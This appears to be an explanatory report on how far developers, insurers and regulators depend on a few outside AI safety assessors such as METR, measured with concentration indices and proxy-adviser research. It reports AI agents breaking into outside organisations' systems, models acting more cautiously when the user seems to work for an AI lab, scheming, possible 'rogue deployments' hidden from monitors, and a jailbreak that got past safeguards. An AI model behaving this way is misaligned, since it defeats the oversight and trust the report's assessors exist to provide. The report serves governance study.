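# Dependence on a single outside AI safety rater or auditor

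## What outside AI safety assessors do and who relies on them

Companies that build advanced AI systems test them before release, and increasingly ask outsiders to test them too. An outside AI safety assessor is any body other than the developer that tests, audits or rates the developer's systems or safety practices. Few such assessors exist. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, most of them nonprofits, that came to prominence within about two months in the autumn of 2026. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems.

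In this report, a client is the organisation being assessed, whether or not it pays. An assessor applies its own guidelines to every client. These are its criteria, thresholds, test environments and scoring rules. The verdict is the assessor's conclusion, which may be a score, a grade, a pass or a written opinion. A relying party is anyone who acts on the verdict, such as a regulator, an insurer, an investor, a customer, or the developer itself when it decides whether to release a model. A false pass is a verdict of no serious problem when there is one.

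Six assessors matter most in late 2026:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete on their own and investigates incidents in which agents misbehave.
- Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions.
- Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory under the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, studies how models behave and how good the tests of that behaviour are.
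- Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes.
- Irregular, which until 2025 traded as Pattern Labs, tests what models can do in offensive cybersecurity.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.

### Tests, audits and ratings

People use the word "evaluation" for several activities, which differ in what the assessor has to see.

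A capability test measures what a system can do. The assessor gives the system questions or scenarios and analyses its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports, for example, that AISI tested the cyber abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the safeguards meant to keep ordinary users from accessing them. Six hours of expert effort produced a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards whatever the request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so its findings applied to an earlier version of the safeguards.

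More generally, a model's behaviour under test may not carry over to ordinary use. Researchers at Transluce reported in August 2026 that models behave somewhat differently depending on who the user appears to be. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI laboratory.

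In an audit of safety practices, the assessor checks whether a company's procedures and safeguards work as the company claims. This requires access to documents, code and staff as well as a model. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, carried out such a review of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents internally. Krywko notes that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves, so the word "audit" is a weaker guarantee of rigor than it is in accounting.

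A published rating compares companies on a common scale, usually using evidence that other people produced. Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. He counts METR's and AISI's capability tests as the first and ratings such as the AI Safety Index as the second, and he doubts that one organisation should do both because they require different skills. The two kinds of work can also go wrong in different ways. A tester may measure badly, while a rater may apply its criteria perfectly but rely on a company's false account of itself.

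### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the best-known rating, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. Institute staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public material such as the technical documents that companies release with their models, and supplemented it with a 35-question survey.

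Seven outside experts then did the grading. They included Robert Trager of Oxford, Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Each gave letter grades in the domains closest to their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the domains to get an overall score on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). It keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

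Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66), followed by OpenAI (C, 2.28), Google DeepMind (C, 2.01) and Meta (D+, 1.32). The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The edition with these grades was still the current one on the Future of Life Institute's website in early December 2026.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that these grades do not certify how safely any model performs in use. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims, has to assume that official reports are truthful, and struggles to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. The survey illustrates this last difficulty, since the five of the nine companies that answered it took the top five places. Safer companies may have more to report and so be readier to answer, but answering also adds evidence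 in a company's favour and is itself one of the 37 indicators.

Raters have no good way to grade a company that discloses little. If they mark it down for silence, companies have a reason to disclose, but the grade is no longer a best estimate of the risk. Buck recalls that AI Lab Watch, another rating project, initially scored Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little, and that this made the project less credible to some Google DeepMind staff.

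### How a verdict reaches the people who rely on it

CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes one such assessment, by METR and Redwood. OpenAI gave one researcher from each group access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The researchers worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions.

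OpenAI then told the two groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. A customer reassured by the summary is therefore relying on OpenAI's word about the patches, as well as on the assessors' findings about the vulnerabilities.

In embedded assessment, the developer chooses outside assessors whose staff work inside the company with access to its internal systems and people. OpenAI named its first embedded assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, on 16 November 2026. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual team members and can choose which employees they speak to. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*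 (2026) add that no assessor can read the company's internal chat, and that this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to more employees and that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet.

Payment arrangements for outside assessors vary. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its assessors compensation, that some decline it, and that payment never depends on the result. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will directly pay its first embedded assessor, the consulting firm Accenture, and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, the kind of arrangement that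 a number of evaluators opposed in an open letter. Paying assessors regardless of the result removes their most direct incentive to please the client, but they still have an interest in being invited back.

The terms on publication have changed most. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 require assessors to get its written approval before publishing, and make the contract terms confidential. Apollo's terms of November 2026, quoted at length by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are looser. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

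For the Index, by contrast, the institute picks the companies and publishes the evidence alongside the grades, and the reviewers volunteer their time. Outsiders can therefore dispute the grades in detail, but only over evidence that was already public or that the companies chose to provide.

The developer is the first to act on assessors' findings, because it fixes the faults and decides on release. Others are starting to rely on assessors too. Under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026, auditors report to a committee of each company's board, and two of the bills before Congress would rely on independent verification organisations (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

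### Why anyone delegates the judgement

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the large developers, acknowledges that few outside organisations can assess the most advanced models rigorously and securely. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. Hardly any insurer or corporate customer could assemble such a team, and many regulators would struggle to do so.

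Much of the evidence is also secret. Developers have commercial reasons to withhold unreleased models and training data, and attackers could exploit the details of their safeguards. An assessor can examine this material under a confidentiality agreement and report only its conclusions. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", meaning that the conclusion depends on facts the report leaves out, not that the practice is disreputable.

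Outside assessment can also make claims about a model's safety more credible. A developer that vouches for its own model has an interest in the answer and may also be honestly mistaken. OpenAI lists protection against "self-confirmation" among its reasons for inviting outside assessors.

These are good reasons to delegate, but each also makes it harder to stop depending on the chosen assessor. If few bodies are qualified, a second opinion is hard to get. Secrecy hampers re-performance, in which a second party repeats the assessor's work from the same evidence to check the verdict. A relying party that wanted an assessor with a trusted name will be slow to question it.

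### Three claims to test

Concern about relying on one assessor bundles together three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

One claim is that a single assessor gains undue influence. Because it applies the same guidelines to many clients, it can shape what all of them measure, build and disclose, including clients whom the guidelines fit badly. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral made this kind of complaint to AFP after finishing last in the Index, saying that the framework does not suit its approach to developing models, which users can download and modify. Mistral is an interested party, so its complaint is weak evidence. The institute also intends the Index to influence companies, since it hopes that public grades will push them towards higher standards. Showing that the influence is undue would require finding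 clients that followed the guidelines when better evidence supported a different approach.

Another claim is that the assessor's errors stay hidden. A client has little reason to challenge a false pass, and those relying on the assessment usually lack the access to discover one. One can test this claim by looking at cases where somebody repeated an assessment or traced an accident back to an earlier verdict.

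The remaining claim is that the assessor's failure harms many parties at once. This could happen through a shared error, where a single mistake in guidelines, tools or data affects the verdicts on several clients. It could also happen without a mistake, if the assessor lost its funding, staff, access or reputation and nobody could take over in time.

Mistakes by a very influential assessor might still be exposed within weeks, and a minor assessor might hide its errors for years without doing much damage.

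### How concentrated the field is

No single firm rates the whole AI industry. The Index comes closest. SaferAI, a research nonprofit, also rates developers' published safety frameworks, and AI Lab Watch has rated their practices more broadly, though it was last updated in September 2025. The Accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and leaves each signatory to hire its own auditor.

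However, the raters are less independent than their number suggests. The Future of Life Institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and draws on evidence that SaferAI supplied, although the Institute's own reviewers do the scoring. It also uses AI Lab Watch's record of published safety research. A factual mistake in SaferAI's evidence could therefore appear in both SaferAI's ratings and the Institute's.

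Assessment is more concentrated within specialties. OpenAI has hired four embedded assessors, but their assignments are largely separate, so it will get only one outside opinion on most of the questions they are studying. METR is examining misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), Apollo is looking for covert subversion, Transluce is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire is analysing the internals of models during training.

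Several developers also use the same assessors. OpenAI listed METR and Apollo among the testers of its o3 model in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Six METR researchers now have employee-level access at Anthropic, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. METR helped document the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, and it is also investigating Anthropic's incidents. *No Lab Scores Above C- on Existential Safety* (Park, 2026), a secondhand account, reports that METR's risk report of May 2026 followed a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

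A board member or official who looks at several developers to learn whether AI agents are escaping their developers' control may well be reading METR's assessment each time.

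## Tracing how much depends on one assessor

An organisation can rely on METR in several places without noticing, because different teams read different reports and nobody compares the names on them. To find the overlap, it helps to start from decisions and work back to the assessors behind them. Take an invented insurer that covers businesses against damage that AI agents cause. It could trace its dependence in five steps:

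1. List every decision that uses a verdict. The insurer decides whether to offer cover, what premium to charge and when to withdraw. It should count verdicts that reach it second-hand, for instance when an underwriter reads a developer's own risk report and the report cites an outside test.
2. Name the assessor behind each verdict, by risk area. Cyber, biology and loss of control need separate entries, each with the date, the model version and what the assessor could see.
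3. Mark automatic reliance, where a law, contract or policy acts on the verdict and the relying party makes no judgement of its own.
4. Look for common sources behind different names. These include staff, funders, test environments, benchmarks and the AI tools that assessors use to analyse results.
5. Ask how soon a substitute could take over if the assessor stopped work or lost its credibility.

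The second step needs the detail about access because the same assessor can do very different amounts of work for different reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. The three METR researchers call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto it but redacted nothing. Sixteen days later, METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks inside the company. An insurer that filed both as "METR on Anthropic, 2026" would have no record of this difference.

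On the third step, a law that requires an audit does not by itself create automatic reliance. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries from January 2028. CNBC (2026) reports that California passed two laws in September 2026, one setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors. The insurer would rely on the auditor automatically if its contracts kept cover in force for as long as the developer held a current audit from a registered auditor, because nobody at the insurer would then have to read the audit.

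### Common sources behind different names

Two assessors with different staff and clients can still make the same mistake if they use the same tool. METR's *Featured Research* notes that METR runs its tests on Hawk, a platform it built on Inspect AI. Inspect AI is an open-source testing framework that AISI created. METR has since released Hawk for others to use, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions at least one government unit among them. A fault in Hawk or Inspect AI could therefore affect both a nonprofit's verdict and a government's. But software with many users and public code has more people looking for its faults, so sharing it may be safer than having each assessor write its own.

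Benchmarks can link assessors in the same way. METR's November estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving relies on Anthropic's own version of an index from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores since October 2025 have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Checking METR's estimate against figures from Epoch or Anthropic would not give a reader three independent measurements.

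Dependence on AI analysis tools is easier to overlook. Anthropic gave METR free tokens, the units developers use to measure model usage, and METR used most of them for data analysis. If the tokens were for Anthropic's own models, as seems likely, METR used its client's product to help process evidence about that client. Any other assessor that used the same model to read its results would share that model's blind spots.

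Links between people are weaker evidence of dependence. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, another safety nonprofit, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR shares a Berkeley coworking space with other AI safety groups, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). People who move between the same few organisations may share assumptions about which risks matter, but working in the same building does not show that they do.

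METR's advisory work may make it harder to get an independent second opinion. METR helped propose the safety policies that most major developers have since adopted, and it contributed to standards for running evaluations. It also works with AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office. An insurer that went to a regulator for a view independent of METR's might find that the regulator had started from METR's methods.

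### Putting a number on concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, turns the insurer's list into one number. To calculate it, take each assessor's percentage share of the assessments, square it, and add the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If one assessor does all the work, the index is 100², or 10,000. If n assessors have equal shares, it is 10,000 divided by n. Dividing 10,000 by the index therefore gives the number of equal-sized assessors that would produce the same concentration.

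Suppose the insurer relies on ten cyber assessments, of which assessor A did seven, B did two and C did one. The index is 70² + 20² + 10² = 4,900 + 400 + 100 = 5,400, equivalent to about 1.9 equal assessors. The insurer then learns that A and B run their tests in the same environment. Counted by environment, nine assessments come from one and one comes from another, so the index is 90² + 10² = 8,200, equivalent to about 1.2 equal environments.

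The right figure depends on which fault the insurer is worried about. It is 8,200 for a bug in the shared environment, which could affect nine of the ten assessments, and 5,400 for a mistake in A's scoring rules, which would not affect B's work. It therefore makes sense to calculate the index once by assessor and once for each common source. None of these figures gives the probability that A and B will err together, which needs a separate calculation.

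The index also ignores how much each assessment matters. Suppose C's one assessment determines whether the insurer covers a developer, and the insurer thinks it matters as much as the other nine together. With a weight of nine for that assessment and one for each of the others, the shares become 39% for A, 11% for B and 50% for C. The index falls to about 4,100, which looks like an improvement, but the insurer depends most on C, which had the smallest share before weighting. The insurer should therefore record the largest weighted share, and which assessor holds it, next to the index.

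Averaging across risk areas hides dependence too. If four assessors each do a quarter of the work, the index is 2,500, but if each covers a different risk, the index within every risk area is 10,000. OpenAI's four embedded assessors, whose assignments barely overlap, come close to this. The index also counts only assessments that took place, so a developer that nobody has tested does not affect it.

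### Who assesses which developer

Public documents are enough to carry out the second step roughly for the leading developers. The table below draws on the list of assessments in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and statements and news reports about OpenAI's and Anthropic's other assessors. "Gap" means that these documents name no outside assessor for 2026. Someone may still have done the work, and the system cards published with developers' models may name testers who published nothing themselves.

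| Developer | Autonomy and AI research | Misbehaviour by AI agents | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR (Claude Opus 5.5; pace of AI research) | METR; Accenture, on whether models act in line with human values (CNBC) | Gap | SecureBio, though Anthropic does not specify its task |
| OpenAI | METR (GPT-5.6 Sol) | METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research | AISI (GPT-5.5; Transformer) | Gap; OpenAI used SecureBio's virology test in 2025 |
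| Google | METR | METR | Gap | Gap |
| Meta | METR | METR | Gap | Gap |
| xAI | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | Gap; METR tested earlier models in 2025 without the companies' involvement | Gap | Gap | Gap |

METR is the only assessor in the autonomy column, which therefore has an index of 10,000. The cyber column also scores 10,000, but it has only one entry, so its score mostly reflects how little is public. Irregular, whose clients include OpenAI, may have done some of the testing missing from the cyber column. For each gap that matters to a decision, the insurer should ask the developer who did the testing, when, and on which version of the model.

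### METR's position across developers

METR lists fifteen evaluation reports on particular models since March 2023. It produced twelve in partnership with developers, all on OpenAI or Anthropic models. The other three cover DeepSeek and Alibaba models that METR tested without the companies' help. METR published at least ten reports in 2026 on developers' models, safeguards or risk assessments, not counting its joint review with Redwood of OpenAI's monitoring system. Seven were about Anthropic alone and two about OpenAI alone.

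The remaining one is the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. Between 16 February and 16 March, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and that model's unedited reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company on what could be made public, and then wrote the joint report.

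METR sorted its evidence into what agents could do, whether they might attempt harm, and whether safeguards would stop them. To assess what agents could do, it used four of its own benchmarks, two from elsewhere, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. It concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

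The report's main advantage for anyone relying on it is that one team put the same questions to four companies. But a mistake in METR's benchmarks or reasoning could affect the conclusion about all four, and no other assessor had comparable access to the companies to check METR's work.

METR also discloses the terms behind the report. The companies could not veto it, which METR calls an improvement on earlier arrangements. However, any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information, and METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says its work relies on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected its judgement calls. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so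 the insurer should not use the report to decide which of the four developers is safest.

METR has publicly disagreed with a client despite good relationships. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

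Outsiders often cannot check METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its November assessment of AI research, saying it could help competitors. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, in a passage that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German. A second analysis is planned, but it will come from Anthropic, METR's client. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company will publish it and that many of METR's conclusions match his own, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

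### How soon a substitute could take over

METR takes no payment for its assessments and is funded by donations, though companies give it access and tokens. It is well funded for its size. CNBC reports that in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, against $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Barnes says the real limit is people. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider interview, gives METR's headcount in August as 35 and its top advertised salary as $503,000. Barnes said she would like a team many times larger.

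By October METR still had fewer than 50 full-time staff, so the six researchers it has placed at Anthropic are between an eighth and a sixth of the organisation. They may still be too few. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, pointing out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Krell's firm sells security services, but the arithmetic supports his point. Putting six people into each of the four companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report would take about half its staff or more.

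Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that money is part of the problem. He and Barnes may both be right. Donors may favour the best-known assessor, which then cannot hire fast enough, and leave potential rivals without the money to hire anyone. METR could make this worse if its salaries draw staff from the few organisations able to replace it. The insurer should ask Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio how many qualified staff they have, how long their funding will last, and how many more clients they could take on.

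Newer assessors are appearing. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how models perform on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round, but its work is very different from investigating rogue agents. AVERI, launched in January 2026 by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed four levels of assurance for AI audits. Accenture could supply more people than any nonprofit could, but Anthropic is paying it directly, and Anthropic itself says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate.

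Qualified people would still need access, which the developers control. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers now get days with a model before release instead of weeks. Researchers often share one connection to the model with a usage cap, so adding a second assessor on those terms could leave each with less testing time. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because developers grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." A substitute assessor would also depend on the developers' goodwill.

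Some tests require infrastructure that few organisations other than the major developers have. For this reason, when OpenAI estimated how dangerous its gpt-oss models could become if an attacker retrained them, it asked outsiders to review its method instead of repeating the experiments. A new assessor also cannot simply continue the old one's series of results. The Frontier Model Forum notes that, without technical standards for these evaluations, assessors design them differently and their results are hard to compare. To tell whether a changed score meant a changed risk, the insurer would need the old and new assessors to test at least one model in common.

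Recent events suggest that replacing an assessor would take roughly four to five months if the replacement already had the staff, the tools and the developer's trust, and longer if it did not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded assessors on 12 September 2026, and the company announced METR's employee-like access on 15 October, nearly five weeks later. OpenAI backed the idea in September and named its assessors in mid-November. The work itself also takes time. METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks.

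An insurer that renews its policies once a year could wait that long, but a developer planning to release a model next month would have to delay the release, accept a shallower test or go ahead without an outside assessment.

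## Measuring how far one assessor's guidelines shape decisions

An insurer that has traced its dependence knows where it uses METR's verdicts, but not how many of its decisions would have been different without them. Economists and lawyers have studied the same problem in company voting, where there are thousands of votes and the results are public.

Shareholders in a listed company vote every year on its directors and, in the United States since 2011, usually on its executives' pay as well. Most vote by proxy, without attending the meeting. A fund with shares in thousands of companies cannot study every ballot, so it buys research and voting recommendations from a proxy adviser. The largest is Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS). According to *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice* (2026), its subscribers include more than 1,500 institutional investors, which vote at 50,000 meetings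 worldwide. *Market for Proxy Advice* (2025) puts the combined market share of ISS and its main rival, Glass Lewis, at over 90%, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration is above 4,000 however the two firms divide that share.

The funds are the relying parties because they pay for the advice and act on it. The companies that ISS evaluates correspond to the AI developers.

### Why agreement is weak evidence of influence

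When ISS opposes a director, that director gets fewer votes. The law professors Choi, Fisch and Kahan (2010), in *The Power of Proxy Advisors*, give four possible reasons:

- ISS and the investors react separately to the same facts, such as a director's poor attendance at board meetings.
- ISS tells investors a fact they did not know, and they judge it for themselves.
- Investors choose ISS because they agree with its criteria, and would leave if the criteria changed.
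- Investors follow the recommendation without having a view of their own.

They argue that the recommendation itself causes the vote only in the last case. An insurer that refuses cover whenever METR reports a serious problem could fit any of these cases, and its record of agreement with METR would look the same in each.

How much damage a mistake by ISS would do depends on why investors agree with it. Investors who already know the facts will not be misled if ISS gets them wrong. Those who rely on ISS for facts but judge for themselves are exposed only to its factual errors. Those who just follow the recommendation are exposed to its errors of both fact and judgement.

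### Two estimates of how many votes ISS moves

Choi and colleagues collected recommendations on about 16,000 nominees for director in uncontested elections at large and medium-sized US companies in 2005 and 2006. Nominees whom ISS opposed received 20.3 percentage points less support than those it backed. When Choi and colleagues controlled for facts that investors could have reacted to on their own, including attendance, share performance and whether the board had ignored an earlier shareholder vote, the gap shrank to 13.1 points for the median nominee. They regard even this as an upper limit, because ISS and investors can both see problems that are missing from the data.

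Choi and colleagues used individual shareholders as a comparison group to estimate ISS's effect more accurately. Individuals rarely see ISS's recommendations in routine elections, so if their support also falls when ISS opposes a director, something else must explain the drop. Nobody counted the two groups' votes separately, so the researchers inferred them from how results varied with the share of each company that institutions owned. When ISS opposed a nominee, support fell by 17.7 points among institutions and 7.0 points among individuals. The difference of 10.7 points is the estimated effect on institutions, which held 60% of the shares on average. The estimated effect on the whole vote was therefore 10.7 × 0.60 = 6.4 points. Based on all their tests, Choi and colleagues concluded that ISS probably moved 6% to 10% of votes.

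This method assumes that, without ISS, institutions would have voted as individuals did. At the time, stockbrokers cast about 19% of all votes on behalf of customers who had sent no instructions, nearly always for the company's candidates, and most of these votes appear in the data as individuals' votes. This makes individuals look more tolerant of bad directors than they were, and makes ISS look more influential than it was. But the method would underestimate ISS's influence if funds that follow ISS would otherwise have paid even less attention than individuals did.

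The finance economists Malenko and Shen (2018) sent the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a study, first published in 2016, that avoids this assumption. In 2010 and 2011, ISS screened companies by total shareholder return (the change in share price plus dividends). It examined executives' pay in depth if a company's return was below its industry's median over both one year and three years, and usually did not otherwise. Companies just below the median were much like those just above it, except that ISS looked harder at their pay plans.

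Just below the threshold, 25% of companies received a negative recommendation on pay, compared with 10% just above it. In Malenko and Shen's graphs, the chance of a negative recommendation rises by about 20 points at the threshold, and average support for the pay plans falls by about 5 points. If only one company in five had its recommendation changed, that average fall implies a fall of 5 ÷ 0.20 = 25 points at each of those companies. Their regressions, which used the 403 votes closest to the threshold, also gave about 25 points.

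Malenko and Shen checked whether investors might have been using the same threshold themselves. ISS dropped the screen in 2012, and support no longer fell at the median that year. Support also did not fall there in the original period's votes on directors, which the screen did not cover. They found no sign that companies had manipulated their returns to meet the threshold. In *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (2016), Malenko warns that the result strictly applies only to pay votes in those two years at companies near the threshold. However, simple comparisons of companies with positive and negative recommendations gave similar figures elsewhere in the sample and in later years.

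### Why the estimates differ

One reason is that the studies cover different votes. Most directors in uncontested elections win easily, and investors may have firm views about whether to oppose one. Votes on pay were new to most American investors in 2011, so investors may have relied more on advice about them. The brokers' automatic votes also diluted any effect of ISS in 2005 and 2006. *Outsourcing Shareholder Voting to Proxy Advisory Firms* (Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal, 2013) notes that exchange rules kept such votes from counting in favour of pay plans.

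The 25-point estimate is also imprecise. Malenko and Shen report that it is significant at the 5% level. If this means, as it usually does, that the estimate was not significant at the 1% level, its 95% confidence interval runs at least from about 6 to about 44 points, which includes Choi and colleagues' whole range.

Malenko and Shen have the better design because they do not have to guess how institutions would have voted without ISS. But they cannot tell whether investors simply followed ISS's recommendation or learned something from its research. ISS studied companies below the threshold more closely, so some investors may have read its report, found a real fault in the pay plan and voted against it for that reason.

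The size of the effect matters to companies because dissent above 20% usually counts as a serious rebuke. Malenko and Shen cite research in which about 80% of British companies that received such a rebuke removed the disputed pay practices. A recommendation that moves 25% of votes can produce a rebuke by itself, while one that moves 6% usually can't unless other investors are already unhappy.

### Why relying parties follow an assessor

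The cheapest way to vote is to follow the adviser's recommendation automatically. In Larcker and colleagues' sample, the average institutional holding was 0.3% of a company's shares. If a fund that size researched a vote, it would pay the whole cost and receive 0.3% of the benefit. Larcker and colleagues name six fund managers that voted with the adviser ISS more than 99% of the time. Shared facts alone are unlikely to produce so much agreement, since ISS and another adviser, Glass Lewis, agreed only 79% of the time when looking at the same pay plans. Malenko and Shen found that ISS had more effect where more of the institutional shareholders held small stakes or traded often, and so had less reason to do their own research.

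Following an adviser can also protect a fund from blame. In 2003 the SEC began requiring mutual funds to disclose their votes. It also advised that a fund would avoid conflicts of interest and meet its duty to vote if it followed an independent third party's policy. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argues that this allowed institutions to shift their liability to the advisers. Laws that incorporated credit ratings gave investors a similar reason to defer. Similarly, a manager at an AI developer who releases a model after METR has judged the risk low has a defence that an internal test could not provide.

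A further reason to follow an assessor is that everyone else can see its verdict. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin modelled this in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). Suppose that many insurers each have to estimate the risk from an AI model. Each wants to be right, but also wants to be close to the others, because an insurer that is wrong alone loses more business than one that is wrong in company. Each has a private signal, such as its own analysis, and all of them see the same public signal, such as METR's verdict. The weight that each insurer puts on the public signal is

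w = a / (a + b(1 − r))

Here a is the precision of the public signal and b is the precision of each private signal. Precision is one divided by the variance of the signal's error, so a more accurate signal has higher precision. The parameter r runs from 0 to just under 1 and measures how much an insurer cares about matching the others rather than being right.

The formula follows from each insurer's best choice, which is (1 − r) times its estimate of the risk plus r times its estimate of the average choice. If all insurers put weight w on the public signal and 1 − w on their private signals, only the public error remains in the average because the private errors cancel out. The weights must then satisfy 1 − w = (1 − rw) × b/(a + b), and solving for w gives the formula.

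If METR's verdict and the insurers' own analyses are equally accurate (a = b = 1), insurers that do not care about matching each other (r = 0) put a weight of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 on the verdict. At r = 0.8, the weight rises to 1/(1 + 0.2) = 0.83, although METR is no more accurate. If the verdict understates the risk by 10 units, the insurers' average estimate is 5 units too low at r = 0 and 8.3 units too low at r = 0.8.

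This does not make a public verdict harmful in itself. In the model, a more accurate public signal makes the insurers' estimates worse on average only when r is above 0.5 and their private information is far more precise than the public signal. At r = 0.8, the private information would have to be more than 8.3 times as precise as the public signal, and few insurers know that much more about a frontier model than METR does.

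The studies of ISS do not measure r. One rough way to tell apart a fund's motives for following ISS is to ask what it would do if nobody could see its vote. A fund that follows ISS to save money would continue, but one that does so to protect itself from blame or to vote as other funds do would have less reason to.

### Complying before the verdict

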